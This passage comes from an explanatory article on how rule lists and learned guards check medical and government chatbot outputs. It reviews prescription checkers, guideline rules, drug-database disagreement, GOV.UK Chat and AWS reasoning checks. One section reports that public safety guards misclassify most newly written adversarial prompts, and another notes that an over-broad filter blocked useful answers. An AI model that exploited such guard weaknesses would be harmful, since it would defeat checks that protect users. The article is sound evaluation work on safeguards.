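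Curated tests often present the facts in labelled fields. The isotretinoin rule can use an entry such as "pregnant: yes" directly, but a real patient may write "the baby is due in May". Test authors also tend to leave out rare kinds of violation. In the theory section's example of 100 forbidden relations, a test made from the 20 most common ones would omit the kinds that account for 31% of violations.

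These causes multiply. Suppose every violation in a curated test matches a rule and the extractor recovers 95% of them, so recall is 95%. In deployment, the list describes only 80% of violations, and the program has the facts it needs for 75% of those:

```
recall = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.57
```

The numbers are invented, but tests on real hospital records show a similar problem.

### Prescriptions from a real hospital

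In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic checkers on 100 sets of inpatient records and prescriptions. The checkers looked for the same kinds of danger as the medicines assistant's filter, but the prescriptions came from doctors, not a language model.

The older checker was the hospital's own rule-based system, with rules that doctors and pharmacists had written by hand and maintained for more than 20 years. In the newer, hybrid checker, a language model divides the review into small checks, such as whether a dose suits the patient. A program looks up the relevant facts in a database built from drug documents, and a language model writes a report from the results. If the patient's record lacks a fact that a check needs, such as kidney function, the hybrid reports an information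 gap, much like the "unknown" verdict in the theory section.

Each set of records went through five types of check, for a total of 500 checks, with 37 real problems among them. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reviewer | Real problems found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 17 of 37 | 0 | 45.9% | 100% |
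| Hospital's rules | 25 of 37 | 23 | 67.6% | 52.1% |
| Hybrid system | 26 of 37 | 9 | 70.3% | 74.3% |

The hospital's rules found none of the problems in special populations, such as patients with poor kidney function or frail older people. Zhu and colleagues explain that hospitals rarely record these facts in structured fields and usually leave them in clinical notes and laboratory reports. A rule that lowers a dose for patients with kidney disease does nothing if the program has no data identifying those patients. The researchers didn't fill in the missing fields by hand and rerun the rules, so some of the rules may have been missing too.

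| Type of problem | Hospital's rules | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|
| Special populations | Found none of the real problems | Found most of them, with perfect or nearly perfect precision |
| Interactions | Lower precision than the hybrid | Perfect or nearly perfect precision |
| Dosage | Lower precision than the hybrid | Perfect or nearly perfect precision |
| Contraindications | Lower precision than the hybrid | Higher precision than the rules |
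| Indications | Lower precision than the hybrid | Precision of 46% |

The hybrid did worst on indications, where it checks whether a drug is meant for the patient's condition. Its precision there was 46%, which fits 6 correct alerts out of 13 and would mean that this check produced 7 of the hybrid's 9 false alarms. Many of them involved saline, which hospitals routinely use to dissolve drugs and flush drips, but package inserts don't list these uses as indications. The check is a form of default deny, because it flags any use that the documents don't list, and here the list was incomplete.

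Overall, the hybrid found only one more problem than the rules did. Since it found most of the special-population problems and the rules found none, the rules must have caught some other problems that the hybrid missed. A hospital that ran both would find more problems than with either alone, but would also get more false alarms.

The comparison may favour the hybrid, because the senior pharmacist identified the 37 real problems in a second review with help from the hybrid's own database. If the old rules correctly flagged a danger that this database lacked, the alert could have counted as false.

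Zhu and colleagues also tested the hybrid on more than 1,000 faulty prescriptions generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model read package inserts and wrote prescriptions that broke their instructions, so every error contradicted the kind of document used to build the hybrid's database. Recall was 95.0% on these cases, compared with 70.3% on the real prescriptions. The real prescriptions contained only 37 problems, so the 95% interval for their recall is wide, from about 54% to 83%, but even its upper end is well below 95.0%.

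### A cancer guideline applied to new patients

Rules can carry over well to new cases when a guideline defines the whole task. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns patients with endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb) to one of four risk groups. Its 12 rules come from tables in European guidelines. For example, if a tumour has a mutation in the gene POLE, the patient is low-risk, even if the tumour looks aggressive under a microscope. If the protein p53 is abnormal, the patient is high-risk, except in some very early cases.

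The system first gathers facts from tissue slides, molecular tests and clinical records. If a decisive rule such as the one for POLE applies, a program assigns the risk group and the language model can't change it. Otherwise, the system applies less decisive rules from the guideline and sends unclear cases to GPT-4o.

Dai and colleagues then applied the same 12 rules, unchanged, to patients from another collection.

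| | Original group, 541 patients | New group, 95 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk group, all patients | 94.3% | 84.2% |
| Share of patients decided by a decisive rule | 51.6% | 17.9% |
| Correct when a decisive rule applied | 270 of 279 | 17 of 17 |
| Correct in the remaining cases | 240 of 262 | 63 of 78 |

(The 270 comes from subtracting the other results.) Neural networks trained on the original group did much worse on the new patients, getting 21% to 31% correct. Dai and colleagues call this a stress test because nobody adapted the networks to the new data.

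The rules worked whenever their inputs were correct. All 15 errors in the new group involved patients with abnormal p53 whose tumours the system had assigned to another molecular type, so the p53 rule never applied. In 14 of these, it put a high-risk patient in a lower-risk group. It correctly identified only 13 of the 27 high-risk patients, a serious failure despite 84% accuracy overall. If it had detected the abnormal p53 in those 15 patients, decisive rules would have settled at least 32 of the 95 cases instead of 17.

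In the original group too, accuracy depended on the kind of data the system had. It was right for 98.6% of patients when it had direct results for the relevant markers, but for 85.2% when it had to infer the tumour type from RNA data. The hospital's prescription rules had a similar weakness with facts that weren't in structured fields.

The guideline is closed, so the rule list should have few gaps. It has only four possible outputs, and its tables cover most combinations of stage, tumour type and mutation. An outside body has already written the policy, and a POLE mutation means the same thing under it in every hospital. Most of the remaining errors come from extraction. A medicines chatbot has no such table for everything its users might ask.

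The reference labels for the new group come from the same guideline as the rules, so the 17 correct decisions there confirm that the program applies the guideline properly, but not that the guideline is right. The rules can also contain mistakes. In the original group, the program wrongly applied the exception to the p53 rule to two patients, and it made the same mistake with each of three language models.

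Dai and colleagues also tested a setup much closer to an output filter. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, choose the risk group on its own, then applied the decisive rules to its answers. GPT-4o had violated these rules in 17.3% of the cases where one applied, and the filter removed every violation. But overall accuracy rose only from 46.0% to 52.9%. The filter corrected about 37 of about 292 wrong answers, because most of the errors were in cases that no decisive rule settled.

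An owner can limit the harm from wrong answers by releasing only the answers that a decisive rule supports. In a simulation on the new group, this policy released 17 correct answers and sent the other 78 cases, including all 15 with wrong answers, to a doctor. The policy was safe on these data but left doctors with 82% of the cases.

### A small table in open-ended conversations

Cruz and Rey-Blanco built a contraindication table for their system, MDIA, and tested the system on a much wider range of requests. The 525 test cases came from real clinicians' conversations and included research questions, patient leaflets and requests for advice.

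The table contains only a few kinds of entry. Besides the loperamide and isotretinoin pairs, it includes anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients with gut bleeding and the MMR vaccine for people with weakened immune systems. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate that the check added 2.2 percentage points to the system's score on all 525 cases and 5.0 points to its score on the adversarial ones.

The overall score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The score also doesn't measure recall, because the benchmark awards points for many qualities of an answer. Cruz and Rey-Blanco developed the system by studying its failures on this benchmark, so some table entries may work better on these cases than on new ones.

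Applying the same table to every kind of task lowered the score by 13.8 points, as the first section described. The narrower version that replaced it does not apply to, for example, a request for talking points to use with a colleague who thinks vaccines cause autism. A medically correct rule about a vaccine can still block a useful answer if the filter applies it to the wrong kind of request.

That trial used only 50 cases, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. Another of their experiments shows that such a small test can be misleading. They added a rule that made the model use a fixed template when a request for a document gave little information. The rule seemed to raise the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases, but it lowered the score by 2.5 points on all 525. The effect also varied by subject, from a gain of 22 points in surgery to a loss of 22 in rheumatology. Those figures are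 rough because there were only 17 surgery cases and 8 rheumatology cases, but a developer who tested only on surgery would probably have kept the rule.

### Expert lists that disagree

The owner of a medicines filter might copy an expert database of drug interactions instead of writing a new list. But these databases differ a good deal, so the choice affects which outputs the filter blocks.

The disagreement is especially large for herbal medicines. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* (2026) studied patients in Vietnam and found 120 herb-drug pairs that at least one of four databases listed as a possible interaction.

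| Number of databases listing the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All four | 2 |
| Three | 3 |
| Two | 11 |
| One | 104 |

On average, a database listed about 36 of the 120 pairs, or 30%. Some listings may reflect caution based on weak evidence, so the average database did not necessarily miss 70% of the dangers. But two filters built from different databases would block very different advice.

Databases can list the same drug interaction but rate its severity differently. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compared their ratings of 107 interactions with drugs that prevent blood clots.

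| Database | Rated "major" | Advice to avoid or substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Micromedex | 65 (60.7%) | 25 (23.4%) |
| Lexicomp | 17 (15.9%) | 16 (15.0%) |
| Drugs.com | 24 (22.4%) | 14 (13.1%) |

A filter that blocked every drug interaction rated "major" would have nearly four times as many rules with Micromedex as with Lexicomp. The databases differed less on which combinations to avoid, so their advice on what to avoid would be a better basis for a list of forbidden pairs than their severity ratings.

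Other comparisons overstate agreement. In *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* (2024), Drugs.com and WebMD gave the same result for 77.2% of 19,652 drug pairs, but for 90.6% of those matching pairs, neither listed an interaction. The databases gave the same severity for only about 24% of the roughly 5,900 pairs that at least one of them listed. They agreed on just 30 contraindicated pairs.

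A missing interaction may also mean that the database doesn't contain the drug. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* (2024) found that 43 psychotropic drugs were absent from Drugs.com, including tiapride, which doctors use to treat alcohol withdrawal. A filter that treated an empty search result as "safe" would pass any advice about combining tiapride with another drug. It should distinguish a drug pair with no listed interaction from a drug that isn't in the database.

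Experts have legitimate reasons to disagree. *An Assessment of Different Decision Support Software* (2024) found poor agreement between two databases for patients with kidney disease, and notes that the publishers use different sources and criteria and accept different levels of risk. Merging all the databases would fill some gaps, but it would also apply the most cautious judgement to every pair and probably cause more false blocks. The owner first has to decide how much risk the intended policy accepts, and the coverage estimates in the previous section depend on that decision.

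### Learned guards on new prompts

A learned guard can also do much better on familiar cases than on new ones, even though it doesn't need anyone to list every forbidden relation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 written for the study.

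The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly. The table shows its results and those of four other guards on the two groups of prompts.

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

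The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain the fall for Qwen3Guard. The mix of prompts doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3Guard's published results imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. The mix would lower the score of a guard that missed many harmful prompts, since 135 of the new prompts were harmful and the public set included hundreds of harmless ones. The guard with the smallest fall, 6.5 points, was already wrong on 44% of the public prompts.

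Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts during training, but a difference in style could also explain the results. He wrote the new prompts himself and chose kinds of attack he expected to succeed, so 33.8% isn't an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. He tested the guards on prompts rather than outputs, and newer guards may do better. Even so, an owner can't rely on a learned guard's benchmark score as evidence that it will catch what the rules miss.

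Zhu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for medicines, using generated prescriptions. A language model without the drug database found 52.3% of the errors, and 39.3% of its alerts were correct. With the database and the step-by-step checks, it found 95.0%, and 79.2% of its alerts were correct. The cases came from package inserts, which favours a system that can look up the same kind of information, but the results suggest that the model's own knowledge was a poor substitute for a written source.

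### Checking answers on a government chatbot

The developers of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British public services, chose to check its answers with a language model. Testers had provoked problematic answers that the team didn't think it could prevent by changing the prompt. The team's decision record, *Output guardrails* (July 2024), sets out three options.

| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
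|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Slower, more expensive and more likely to reach usage limits |
| One model call for all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the complex prompt might fail |
| A model trained on examples | Accurate and tailored to the service | Needs a large training set and retraining |

The team chose to check each of the chatbot's finished answers with a single call to GPT-4o, because this method had shown good accuracy in early tests and could be ready before a live pilot. If an answer failed, the user would see a general message that didn't identify the broken rule. The team ran out of time to finish training its own model, so it couldn't properly compare the two options.

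In the pilot, the team planned to measure accuracy, with particular attention to false blocks, and to investigate whether the order of the rules mattered. It accepted that some inappropriate answers would get through because the pilot was closed. That is reasonable with a small group of testers, but less so when anyone can use the service.

In November 2024, *GOV.UK Chat* reported that the team had strengthened its output checks after earlier tests and would keep adapting them to real use. Later pilots included a manual review of more than 1,000 questions and answers, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. It may have left some of the other 12% unanswered because it couldn't find the right guidance, not because the filter wrongly blocked an answer. To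 measure false blocks, reviewers would have to read the answers that the filter withheld.

The developers also narrowed the task. A language model assigns each question to one of a fixed set of response types, and the chatbot has instructions to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). This gives the service some of the advantages of a closed guideline, but users can still ask about anything in any words.

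Checking a finished answer also adds to the wait, which averaged 10.7 seconds in testing. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes a plan to show users the start of an answer while the model is still writing. The team would first have to redesign some of its safety checks, presumably because a filter can't block a sentence that the user has already read.

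### Reporting what the rules don't settle

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker that reveals some gaps in a rule list. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* defines a policy as a set of formal logic rules and a list of the variables they use. A language model translates the text into those variables, and a logic program tests the text's claims against the rules. The checker returns one of several findings, most of which are listed in AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*.

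| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules imply the claim. |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules. |
| Satisfiable | The claim is consistent with the rules, but they don't settle it. |
| Impossible | The premises or the rules conflict, so the checker can't judge the claim. |
| Translation ambiguous | The checker can't settle on one logical reading of the text. |
| No translations | The text falls outside the policy's scope. |

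The last meaning comes from a training course, Educative's *Automated Reasoning Checks*.

Suppose a policy forbids combining a PDE5 inhibitor with a nitrate, and the model writes, "You can take tadalafil with your nitroglycerin spray." If the policy has no variable for tadalafil, the checker should return "no translations". If it has the variable but no fact stating that tadalafil is a PDE5 inhibitor, the checker should return "satisfiable". A simple filter would pass the sentence in both cases without indicating that anything was missing.

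The owner still has to decide what to do with each finding. An application that blocks only invalid claims uses default allow and will release the tadalafil sentence. Under default deny, the application releases only valid claims, which causes false blocks in ordinary prose. It can also send unsettled claims to a person, but this is practical only if there aren't too many.

Each finding also comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that this score applies to the translation from ordinary language into logic. So a score of 1.0 doesn't mean the rules are complete.

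AWS recommends two kinds of test before deployment. Automatically generated scenarios check whether the rules are correct, and sample questions and answers check the translation. Testing them separately helps an owner find out whether the rules or the translation is at fault, as the pharmacist did by correcting the extracted relations by hand. But a scenario generated from the policy can presumably use only the variables already in it, so it won't reveal that tadalafil is missing. An owner is more likely to discover that by reading the real answers that produced "no translations".
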